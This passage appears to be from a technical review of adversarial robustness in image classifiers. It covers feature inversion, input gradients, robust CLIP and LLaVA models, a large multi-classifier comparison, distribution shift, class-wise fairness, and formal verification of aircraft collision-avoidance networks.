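A broader explanation for the transfer results is that robust networks learn features closer to those people use. People don't notice small pixel changes, and a network that has to ignore them too can't rely on patterns those changes would disrupt, even predictive ones. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues examined this idea in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) by trying to recover images from their features.

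They took two photographs, a source and a target, and altered the source until its features matched the target's as closely as possible:

minimise over changes δ: the ℓ2 distance between R(source + δ) and R(target)

R(x) stands for the features of picture x. The search adjusted the pixels over 10,000 small steps, with almost no limit on the total change. It used only the network's features, with no other information about what a realistic picture looks like.

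With a standard ResNet-50, the result usually still looked like the source, even though its features nearly matched the target's. Images that look unrelated to a person can therefore have nearly the same features in this network. With a robust ResNet-50, the result resembled the target in its main visible features, whichever source the search started from. This held even when the search started from random noise or the target's class was not in the training data.

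Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the source picture could change. A small change was enough to bring the standard network's features close to the target's. The robust network's features came close only when the limit was much larger than the budget of 3 used in training, so adversarial training had affected how the network responded to changes well beyond that budget.

They also altered pictures to maximise the value of a single feature. In the robust network, this added recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, and the same feature produced the same pattern from different starting pictures. In the standard network, it mostly produced patterns that were meaningless to people.

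The robust network was less accurate than the standard one, scoring 92.39% against 98.01% on Restricted ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, where the reconstructions looked much the same, the robust network scored 57.90% and the standard one 76.13%. Recognisable features therefore don't guarantee accurate classification. The evidence for resemblance also comes mostly from looking at examples, because Engstrom and colleagues didn't ask people to identify the reconstructed pictures.

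Later work trained separate networks to reconstruct the images. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion* (2021), an image generator received a robust classifier's label scores and produced pictures that a person could mistake for the originals at a glance. Such a generator learns what pictures usually look like, so it may add some details that aren't in the scores. Rojas Gomez (2022), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, found that pictures were easier to recover from more robust networks and pointed out the security risk. If a company stores features instead of photographs to protect people's privacy, robust features could reveal more about the photographs than ordinary features would.

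### Recognisable gradients and interpretability

An *input gradient* measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the loss. Attackers use it to decide how to alter a picture, but it also shows which parts of the picture most affect the network's answer. When Tsipras and colleagues displayed these gradients as pictures, those of standard networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object.

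They also attacked the networks, mostly with budgets much larger than those used in training (up to 50 times larger on Restricted ImageNet). The altered pictures for robust networks often looked like members of another class, while those for standard networks looked like noisy versions of the originals. This is some evidence against gradient masking, since following the robust networks' gradients led to real changes of class.

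These pictures show that a robust network's answers depend on things a person can see, but not how the network combines them. For example, a network could respond to the edges of a dog and still use them in a way nobody would guess. A gradient also only describes the effect of tiny changes to one input image. Tsipras and colleagues call their experiments "only exploratory", and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues treat the claim that robust networks are easier to understand as still unconfirmed.

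Appachi Senthilkumar's bachelor's thesis, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (2024), measures the plausibility of *counterfactuals* instead of relying on visual impressions. Counterfactuals are inputs altered until the network assigns them to a different, chosen class. They count as plausible if they lie close to real examples of the new class. The thesis compares one standard and three adversarially trained networks on each of two data sets.

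On MNIST digits, the robust networks produced more plausible counterfactuals, and stronger adversarial training improved them further. On a table of California house prices, the advantage held only near the decision boundary. When the search continued beyond the boundary towards what the network treats as a typical member of the class, robust training gave no clear benefit. The networks were very small, with one hidden layer each, but the result suggests that the benefit depends on the kind of data. People ignore tiny changes in pixels, but a small change in a column of a table can be meaningful. Plausibility is also only a partial test of interpretability, because it doesn't measure whether people can predict or explain the network's answers.

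### Large vision and vision-language models

Many developers now start from models trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. CLIP, one of the most widely used, consists of an image network and a text network trained together on pictures and their captions. Both networks produce features in the same space, so CLIP can classify a picture without further training by finding the class description whose features are closest to the picture's.

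The best result for robust pre-training comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*. Earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, briefly trained an existing CLIP model on adversarial ImageNet images. Wang and colleagues instead used adversarial training from the start, on about a billion images from the web, and called the resulting model ΔCLIP. All scores below are percentages, and the TeCoA and FARE models were trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

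| Test | Standard CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 74.9 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 89.1 | 74.4 | 80.2 | 91.3 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be hard) | 77.5 | 19.8 | 23.7 | 46.1 |
| Finding a picture's caption (COCO) | 58.0 | 32.9 | 45.9 | 68.4 |
| ImageNet under attack, 4/255 | 0 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 60.0 |

ΔCLIP beat standard CLIP on six of ten tests with unaltered pictures and was much more robust. However, it is also larger and was trained on different data, including computer-written captions, so adversarial training may not explain the six wins. It may not explain the low ImageNet-A score either, since a standard CLIP model trained on another public data set scored 46.5% there, almost the same as ΔCLIP.

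The strongest counterevidence comes from LLaVA, a system that passes CLIP's image features to a language model so that it can describe pictures and answer questions about them. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares versions of LLaVA with different image networks. The version with standard CLIP did best on unaltered pictures, even though some of the robust image networks were larger, but its scores fell almost to zero under attack. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) also reports that standard CLIP did best on unaltered pictures, with large robust networks fairly close behind. In its tests, attackers could make the version with standard CLIP produce any output they chose, while the versions with large robust networks resisted these attacks.

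For these systems, robust pre-training provides robustness but modestly lowers ordinary performance, whereas Salman and colleagues found a gain in accuracy. It can also make further adversarial training possible. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training of LLaVA failed completely with standard CLIP but made the system more robust with ΔCLIP.

A robust starting point matters less when the developer can run long adversarial training on the new task. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pre-trained image networks on six tasks with little training data, adversarially training them on each. Robust networks were clearly the best choice when computation was scarce. With more computation, convolutional networks trained normally on large labelled data sets often did best, and robust pre-training helped larger networks less. Only five of the networks had robust pre-training,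 all on the 1,000-class ImageNet, while some of the others had learned from about two billion pictures, so the comparison partly reflects the amount of pre-training data.

In one theoretical setting, robust pre-training is necessary for the best possible robustness on new tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. The tasks, much like those of Schmidt and colleagues, involve two classes with normally distributed features. After adversarial pre-training, a deep enough model approaches the lowest possible robust error on every task in the family, including new ones, even though the examples in its input are unaltered. A model with standard pre-training can't reach that error even with unlimited tasks and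 examples.

Publishing robust networks for others to build on can also help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of 36 image networks, found that adversarial examples made against robust networks fooled other networks more often than those made against standard ones. The paper attributes this to robust networks relying on features that many networks share, so an attack on those features works on many networks.

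## Calibration, fairness and natural changes to images: 326 classifiers

An accurate classifier that is hard to fool can still be overconfident, do badly on blurred photographs, or recognise cars far better than cats. Hesse and colleagues measured nine such qualities in 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. Their data can be used to compare standard networks with adversarially trained versions of the same designs, and to compare the qualities with one another across the whole collection.

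### The nine measures

To measure adversarial robustness, they attacked the test images with FGSM, the one-step attack behind the panda example, and with ten steps of PGD, both with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They divided the accuracy under each attack by ordinary accuracy, then took the geometric mean of the two ratios (the square root of their product).

They measured robustness to natural changes in the same way. ImageNet-C is a copy of the test pictures with corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. *Corruption robustness* is accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by ordinary accuracy. *Robustness to new domains* combines the same ratio for five sets of unusual pictures, including sketches and silhouettes.

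The division keeps a network from scoring well merely because it is more accurate on ordinary pictures. A network with a higher ratio can still label fewer altered pictures correctly.

*Calibration* is the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right. If a network makes 100 predictions with about 80% confidence and 70 are correct, its confidence is about 10 percentage points too high. The expected calibration error is the average size of this gap across 15 groups of predictions, sorted by confidence, with larger groups given more weight. Hesse and colleagues combined it with a second measure that calculates the gaps separately for each of the 1,000 classes. For any one image, a network gives almost no confidence to nearly all classes, so the second measure is tiny, which makes the combined score small too. A score of 0.0056 therefore doesn't mean that confidence is off by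 half a percentage point.

*Class balance* stands in for fairness. It combines 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across the 1,000 classes with the same calculation for average confidence. A score of 0.80 means that classes typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points.

*Shape bias* is measured on edited pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. It is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. *Object focus* is lower for networks that lose accuracy when the object appears against a background from another class. The ninth quality is the number of weights, a rough measure of the resources a network needs.

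### Eleven pairs of networks

Hesse and colleagues compared 11 adversarially trained networks with standard networks of matching design. The last column of the table gives the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Quality | Standard | Adversarially trained | p-value |
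|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 | below 0.05 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.12 | 0.52 | below 0.05 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 | below 0.05 |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 | below 0.1 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0056 | 0.0068 | below 0.2 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.2 or more |
| Robustness to new domains | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.2 or more |
| Object focus | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.2 or more |

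The 8-point loss of accuracy is close to the average that Bunzel found for robust ImageNet networks. Shape bias changes more than anything else except robustness. When shape and texture conflict, standard networks follow the shape 29% of the time and robust ones 72%. This fits the reconstructions by Engstrom and colleagues, in which robust features captured the main visible form of an object. Texture consists largely of fine detail, which a small attack can disrupt more easily than an outline.

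The evidence for the other changes is weaker. Hesse and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to new domains, but the rise from 0.60 to 0.63 could easily be chance. It also disappears if we undo the division by accuracy. Multiplying the average scores by the average accuracies gives roughly 49% accuracy on new domains for the standard networks and 47% for the robust ones, and 54% and 46% on corrupted pictures. Switching to a robust network would therefore probably lead to more mistakes on both kinds of picture.

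With only 11 pairs, the comparison could also miss effects of moderate size. The pairs include nine distinct standard networks, because two of them are each matched with two robust networks.

### Correlations across the collection

Across all 326 networks, adversarial robustness rises with accuracy, shape bias and the number of weights. It has no significant correlation with corruption robustness (p = 0.84), robustness to new domains (p = 0.15) or calibration error. Accuracy and class balance are strongly correlated, so more accurate networks tend to treat the classes more evenly.

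The main text of *Beyond Accuracy* lists significant correlations between calibration error and only three other qualities: robustness to new domains, class balance and shape bias. An appendix contradicts this by adding accuracy to the list, with more accurate networks being better calibrated.

Adversarial and corruption robustness were uncorrelated overall, but convolutional networks and transformers showed opposite patterns. Among convolutional networks, the more adversarially robust ones were less robust to corruptions and new domains, while among transformers they were more robust to both. The negative correlation appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, not in those trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes.

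Vision-language models such as CLIP show that robustness to new domains doesn't imply adversarial robustness. In one comparison, 24 vision-language models scored 1.00 on new domains, meaning that on average they lost no accuracy on sketches and silhouettes. Standard networks with the same image components scored 0.56. But on adversarial robustness, the vision-language models scored 0.10 and the standard networks 0.18.

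### A positive correlation despite a loss from training

Adversarial training lowered accuracy in the 11 pairs, yet the more accurate classifiers in the whole collection tend to be more adversarially robust. An invented example shows how both can be true. Networks A to E had standard training, each on more data than the one before. The sixth network is an adversarially trained copy of E.

| Network | Accuracy | Correct answers that survive an attack |
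|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6% |
| B | 65% | 9% |
| C | 70% | 12% |
| D | 75% | 15% |
| E | 80% | 18% |
| E, adversarially trained | 72% | 58% |

Adversarial training lowered E's accuracy by 8 points, but Spearman's ρ across the six networks is still 0.83. More data improved both qualities in A to E, so five of the six networks lie on a rising line, and the one network off it isn't enough to reverse the overall correlation.

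If we add adversarially trained copies of A, B, C and D, each 8 points less accurate and 40 points more robust than the original, the correlation across the ten networks drops to 0.04. Adversarial training has the same effect as before, so the drop comes only from the different mix of networks.

Hesse and colleagues present their positive correlation as support for Yang and colleagues and evidence against Tsipras and colleagues, but it can't settle that dispute. Tsipras and colleagues ask what happens to accuracy when a classifier for a given task has to be robust, and the 11 pairs come much closer to testing this than the correlation does.

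### Why smaller collections gave other answers

Several earlier studies had reached different conclusions from smaller collections. Hesse and colleagues repeated four of their findings with similar networks and reproduced three.

Grabinski and colleagues (2022) had found that adversarial training improves calibration. In three pairs of standard and robust ResNet-type networks like theirs, the expected calibration error was 0.27 for the standard networks and 0.09 for the robust ones. Across all 11 pairs, which include transformers and newer convolutional designs, the robust networks tended to be slightly worse calibrated.

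Another group had reported that, within a given kind of network, adversarial robustness rises with robustness to corruptions and to new domains. In a similar collection of networks, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.69, but neither is significant across all 326 networks. Similarly, Minderer and colleagues' finding that longer training harms calibration held for a few ResNets but not for a wider range of designs. The only finding that failed to replicate was a 2017 result that more accurate networks are worse calibrated. The repeat used only two networks, and the more accurate one had the lower calibration error.

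Hesse and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the small collections of networks. That is probably right for the correlations, since the invented example shows how much correlations depend on which networks are included. Some of the reversal for calibration could also come from a change of measure, because the repeats used the expected calibration error alone, while the larger comparisons used the combined score.

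### How much depends on the attack

The choice of attack affects measured robustness more than these conclusions suggest. One comparison covers three modern training recipes, A1, A2 and A3, which use long training and heavily altered images but no adversarial examples. The longest, A1, raised adversarial robustness from 0.12 to 0.47, close to the 0.52 of the adversarially trained networks. When Hesse and colleagues used AutoAttack instead, the A1 networks scored only 0.05.

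Most of that apparent robustness therefore came from weak attacks, the problem that AutoAttack was designed to expose. The A1 networks also scored only 0.06 on corruption robustness, against 0.50 for the standard versions. The comparison covers 19 designs with three recipes each, so such networks may be a noticeable part of the collection. They would lower the correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness.

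Robustness gains from other kinds of training also shrink. Networks trained first on unlabelled images and then on ImageNet labels were more accurate than standard ones (0.84 against 0.81) and seemed more robust (0.24 against 0.16), but both groups scored 0.07 for robustness under AutoAttack.

Hesse and colleagues preferred the weaker attacks because AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly every standard network to close to zero, which leaves little difference to compare. They report that every significant correlation stayed the same under AutoAttack, but the two measures of robustness rank the networks only moderately alike, with a correlation of 0.64. In their overall ranking, which combines all nine qualities, none of the top five networks was adversarially trained, whereas the top five were all adversarially trained when the ranking used AutoAttack.

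The adversarially trained networks scored higher under AutoAttack (0.68) than under the weaker attacks (0.52). A stronger attack can't leave more correct answers with the same budget, so the budgets probably differed.

Hesse and colleagues describe all their measures as proxies and warn that other tests could lead to other conclusions. Class balance is perhaps the weakest proxy, because equal accuracy on 1,000 kinds of animal and object is poor evidence of whether a system treats groups of people fairly.

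### Why natural changes differ from attacks

A perturbation budget allows any small change to an image, whereas fog and blur are large changes of a few particular kinds. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a photograph of a rose hip. Adding noise, blurring the picture or changing its colour saturation can alter some pixel values by 240 steps out of 255, which is 30 times the usual budget of 8, and the picture still clearly shows a rose hip. Another change with the same ℓ∞ size turns the picture into something else.

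Therefore, no ℓ∞ budget can include all the harmless changes and exclude the ones that alter the label. Muthukumar and colleagues propose measuring a change by how far it moves the picture towards training pictures of other classes. By this measure, blur and noise can count as small even when they alter many pixels a lot. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 is not guaranteed to resist such changes, so its resistance has to be tested.

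Before Hesse and colleagues, Taori and colleagues (2020) and Miller and colleagues (2021) had studied how models handle natural changes. They tested more than 200 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, under very similar conditions, according to *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022), which builds on their method. Miller and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original kind of data and accuracy on new kinds, and the 326 networks show a similar association.

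### Whether robust accuracy survives a shift

Those studies tested networks on changed images without attacking them, whereas *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did both. It attacked 706 robust networks, 187 of them published and the rest trained for the study, using images that differed from the training data. These included newly collected test sets and images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths.

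Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks and 27 points for ImageNet networks. The next table shows three CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy after shift | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust in the study | 93.25% | 76.04% | 70.76% | 44.49% |
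| Zhang and colleagues' network | 84.92% | 66.51% | 52.68% | 31.68% |
| Trained to withstand corruptions | 96.56% | 83.54% | 1.00% | 0.50% |

The last network has the highest accuracy after the shift but almost no adversarial robustness. Training for natural changes did nothing useful against attacks.

Li and colleagues stress that the most robust networks lose the most points of robust accuracy after the shift, and they describe diminishing returns. But the most robust network doesn't lose a larger share of its robust accuracy than the less robust network of Zhang and colleagues. It keeps 63% after the shift, while theirs keeps 60%.

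Robust accuracy before the shift also predicts robust accuracy after it remarkably well. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the fitted lines are:

newly collected pictures: robust accuracy after = 0.64 × robust accuracy before − 6.30

corrupted pictures: robust accuracy after = 0.79 × robust accuracy before − 4.16

Each line accounts for at least 98% of the variation between networks. A gain of 10 points on the original test set goes with a gain of about 6 points on newly collected pictures and 8 on corrupted ones. Croce and colleagues had earlier seen a linear trend for three kinds of shift, but Li and colleagues consider that result a poor basis for prediction because it came from 39 networks of only two closely related types.

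If the first line held throughout, a CIFAR-10 network with 100% robust accuracy would still have only about 58% robust accuracy on newly collected pictures. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues predict a ceiling of 43% under these shifts. They conclude that robustness under shift needs new methods. The ceilings are rough guides at best, because they extend the lines far beyond any existing network. The trend was also weaker for some shifts, such as fog and noise, and the networks that departed from it were mostly the better ones.

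Some departures were large. One method lost 46 points of robust accuracy when Gaussian noise was added, compared with an average loss of 9. A developer could not have predicted this from its result on ordinary test images alone.

Li and colleagues also changed the attack instead of the pictures, using larger budgets, other distance measures and attacks that recolour or bend the image. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 42 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks. Robust accuracy against the original attack predicted robustness to recolouring and bending much less well, accounting for 62% of the variation.

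Adversarial training made networks' behaviour on corrupted images more predictable. Ordinary accuracy explained 84% of the variation in accuracy under Gaussian noise among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, but practically none of it among standard ones.

### Relying on the background

A shift can also change which features go together. In Waterbirds, a data set often used to study this, most training pictures show water birds in front of water and land birds in front of land. A network can classify most of them correctly by using the background, but then fail on a duck in a forest. Features like the background are called *spurious* because they predict the label in the training data without determining it.

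Moayeri and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial training can make a network rely more on spurious features. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when this happens for linear classifiers. Their data have a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious feature that only sometimes does. They trained one classifier on clean data, altered the data to mislead it, trained a second on the altered data, and tested the second on data where the spurious feature is useless.

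A rough calculation shows why the outcome can go either way. Suppose the core feature and the background each have the value 1 when they point to the right label and −1 when they point to the wrong one, plus some noise. If the background agrees with the label in 70% of the training data, its average value in the direction of the right label is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The average for the core feature, which always agrees, is 1. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.2 subtracts 0.2 from each, leaving 0.2 for the background and 0.8 for the core feature. This raises the ratio of the core feature to the background from 2.5 to 4, so we might expect the second classifier to rely more on the core feature.

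If the background instead agrees 95% of the time and has values of 3 and −3, its average pull is 2.7. The attack reduces that to 2.5 and the core feature from 1 to 0.8, so the background goes from 2.7 times as strong as the core feature to 3.1 times. This happens because an attack of fixed size removes a larger share of the weaker feature.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern in their theory and in experiments. Training on ℓ∞ attacks improved robustness to the shift when the spurious correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to read than the spurious one. It harmed robustness when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to read. They saw no consistent benefit from training on ℓ2 attacks. Ordinary adversarial training, with a fresh attack at every step, gave similar results.

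The experiments used artificial data with two features, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good way to measure how easy a feature is to read in real photographs. Their result shows that adversarial training need not increase reliance on spurious features, but developers can't yet use it to predict what will happen on a particular data set.

### The hardest classes lose most

The small drop in class balance among the 11 pairs is an average over 1,000 classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, looked at individual classes and found much larger differences. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 both normally and with PGD at a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, so a shortage of examples can't explain these differences.

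| Class | Error, standard network | Error, robust network | Error of robust network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The standard network mislabelled every picture under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 66% for cars and 17% for cats, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 4 points for cars and more than 23 for cats. Of the unaltered pictures that the adversarially trained network labelled correctly, about 70% of cars but only 27% of cats stayed correct under attack.

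However, the error on cars also more than tripled, so the classes' errors grew by about the same proportion. The gap may have widened only because the network became worse overall. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility and answer it with a model in which average accuracy hardly changes.

The model has two classes with normally distributed features, centred at equal distances on either side of zero. The "hard" class is more spread out than the "easy" one. With a single feature, a linear classifier only has to choose a threshold. If the easy class is centred at −2 with standard deviation 1, and the hard class at 2 with standard deviation 2, the most accurate threshold is −0.34, which gives an error of 4.8% on the easy class and 12.1% on the hard one.

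Now an attacker can move every example by 0.5 towards the other class. The threshold with the lowest robust error is −0.08, which would be the best threshold without an attack if the classes were centred at −1.5 and 1.5. On unattacked data, the error on the easy class falls to 2.8% and the error on the hard class rises to 14.9%. Average error rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but the gap between the classes grows from about 7 percentage points to 12.

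The threshold moves because the attack affects the easy class more. That class is more compact, so a shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation for it but only a quarter for the hard class. Minimising total robust error therefore moves the threshold towards the hard class, which lowers the easy class's error and raises the hard class's. Xu and colleagues proved that the errors change in these directions for any number of features, as long as the attack budget is smaller than the distance of each class centre from zero.

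The argument shows that adversarial training can widen the gap without a general loss of accuracy, but not how much of the gap in the CIFAR-10 experiment arose this way. The easy class improves in the model, but all four classes in the table got worse in the experiment. Real classes can also be hard for other reasons. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found similar gaps across many data sets and designs and traced them partly to classes that resemble each other, such as cats and dogs.

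### Helping the weakest classes

An attacker can choose which class to target, so the robust accuracy of the weakest class may matter more than the average. Xu and colleagues' remedy is to give the weaker classes more weight in training and train them against larger perturbations. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the labels instead.

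A *soft label* spreads some of the confidence over the wrong classes, for example 80% for "cat" and 20% shared among the others. In a first experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave the correct class 95% on the hard classes and 65% on the easy ones, instead of 80% on every class. A higher percentage pushes the network harder to get that class right. Robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while average robust accuracy stayed about the same.

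The full method takes its soft labels from a larger robust network, the teacher. After each pass through the training data, it sharpens the teacher's labels for classes where the smaller network does worse than average and softens them for the others. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, weakest class |
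|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 84.03% | 46.44% | 16.80% |
| Xu and colleagues' remedy | 82.29% | 46.54% | 28.10% |
| Teacher's labels, unadjusted | 82.94% | 51.25% | 25.50% |
| Teacher's labels, adjusted by class | 83.04% | 50.25% | 31.00% |

Adjusting the labels raised robust accuracy by 5.5 points for the weakest class but lowered it by 1 point on average, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The weakest class is still 19 points below the average. On CIFAR-100, the method raised the robust accuracy of the weakest tenth of the classes from 3.7% to only 5.6%, while ordinary accuracy and average robust accuracy each fell by about 1 point.

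Trying to make a network fairer can also make it less robust. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites work by Tran and colleagues in which fairness methods moved the decision boundary closer to the training examples on average, which made those examples easier to attack. Giving under-represented groups more influence in training can make those groups more vulnerable.

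All these remedies require retraining. *GF-Score* (2026) points out that they don't help someone evaluate a finished network, and introduces a way to measure, without running attacks, how unevenly the network's certified robustness is spread across classes.

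## What a proof of robustness covers: aircraft collision avoidance and digit recognition

A verifier can prove how a network behaves on every input in a region, including inputs no one has tried. But each proof covers only the property someone specified, and robustness is one of several properties a developer may want.

### Ten safety properties and a separate robustness test

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

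Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options, which are "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can stay on course, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).

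Earlier testing included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can miss failures because a network accepts infinitely many combinations of inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier of the same name and used it to check ten properties of these networks.

Each property consists of conditions on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. For example, the networks must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Written out in full, the property is:

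if the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and heading at least 3.10 radians away from the aircraft's own heading, and the aircraft and intruder are flying at 980 and 960 feet per second or more,

then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the "if" conditions but breaks the "then" condition. If none exists, the property holds throughout the region. The search is hard because the network has 300 ReLU units, each of which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we knew which units received positive numbers, the rest would be linear arithmetic, which the standard simplex method can handle, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Reluplex therefore starts without assuming which case applies to any unit. It repairs units whose inputs and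 outputs don't match, and considers the two cases separately only for units that it has to repair repeatedly. Considering both cases for about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

The head-on property held for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested it, and the proofs took less than eight hours in total. Under another property, the network should advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the intruder is at a very different height and the previous advice was "weak left". Reluplex found a counterexample, which confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations.

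A counterexample can also reveal a badly chosen property. One property required that the advice "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

Katz and colleagues checked robustness separately, for one network and five arbitrarily chosen inputs. They asked whether changing each number in an input by up to δ could change the advice, with δ between 0.01 and 0.1. The advice was stable at every δ they tried around three of the inputs, while around the other two it was stable at 0.025 but not at 0.05.

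Neither kind of result implies the other. The head-on property forbids only "clear of conflict", so a network could satisfy it even if a tiny change in the inputs switched its advice from a strong left turn to a strong right one. A network could also be robust but violate the property, if it advised "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter and small changes in the inputs didn't alter that advice. Neither result proves that aircraft following the advice won't collide, because that depends on a whole sequence of advice and movements. Katz and colleagues left that proof for future work.

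### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Current verifiers mostly use *branch-and-bound*. They calculate rough limits on the network's scores over the whole region, and if these don't settle the question, they split the problem into smaller cases and calculate tighter limits for each. With graphics processors, researchers now apply this method to seven-layer image classifiers and pictures of up to 64 by 64 pixels. Running time can still grow exponentially with the network's size, and Brau and colleagues consider complete verification too slow for systems that must respond in real time.

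Whether a verifier succeeds also depends on how the network was trained. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) gave a verifier up to 600 seconds per picture. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255, but the verifier certified correct answers for 1.2% of the first 500 test pictures. For a network trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the certified share was 17.4% at 1/255.

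*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists the certified accuracy of five adversarially trained networks as approximately zero, because the verifier certified none of the first ten pictures for each. Ten pictures are too few to establish this, since a network with a true certified accuracy of 17.4% would still have none certified in a sample of ten about 15% of the time.

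### Which guarantees imply which

A limit on how fast a network's scores can change gives a certificate without any search. Suppose the scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so that moving the input by an ℓ2 distance r moves the list of scores by at most L × r. The winning score can then fall while the runner-up rises, but the gap between them can shrink by at most √2 × L × r. The answer therefore can't change within a radius of

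(winning score − runner-up) / (√2 × L)

If the lead is 2 and L is 1, the certified radius is 1.41. If the best available estimate of L is 10, the radius is only 0.14, even if the true L is much smaller. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a quick estimate of L, but the estimate is usually far too high. Brau and colleagues therefore recommend building networks with a small known L and training them to produce large leads.

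Certified accuracy can't exceed robust accuracy, which can't exceed ordinary accuracy. Whether other implications hold depends on the definition of robustness. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions, each of which requires a condition to hold for every change within the budget ε.

| Definition | Requirement |
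|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct label keeps the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | Confidence in the correct label stays above a threshold η |
| Standard robustness | The output moves by at most δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | The output moves by at most L times the size of the input change |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = L × ε. For example, with L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the output can change by at most 1. The reverse doesn't hold, because an output can change very steeply and still change by no more than δ in total.

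Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, since no other label can then have as much confidence as the correct one. With η = 0.4, the correct label could have 42% confidence and a wrong one 45%. Classification robustness does not imply strong classification robustness, because the correct label can have the highest confidence with only 40%, which would not meet a threshold of η = 0.5.

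The two classification definitions do not imply the other two, or vice versa. The label may change from 7 to 9 when the network's confidence that a digit is a 7 falls only slightly, from 51% to 49%, but it stays the same when that confidence rises from 51% to 91%. A limit on how much the output can change guarantees that the label stays the same only when the winning label has a large enough lead, which is why the formula for the certified radius includes the lead.

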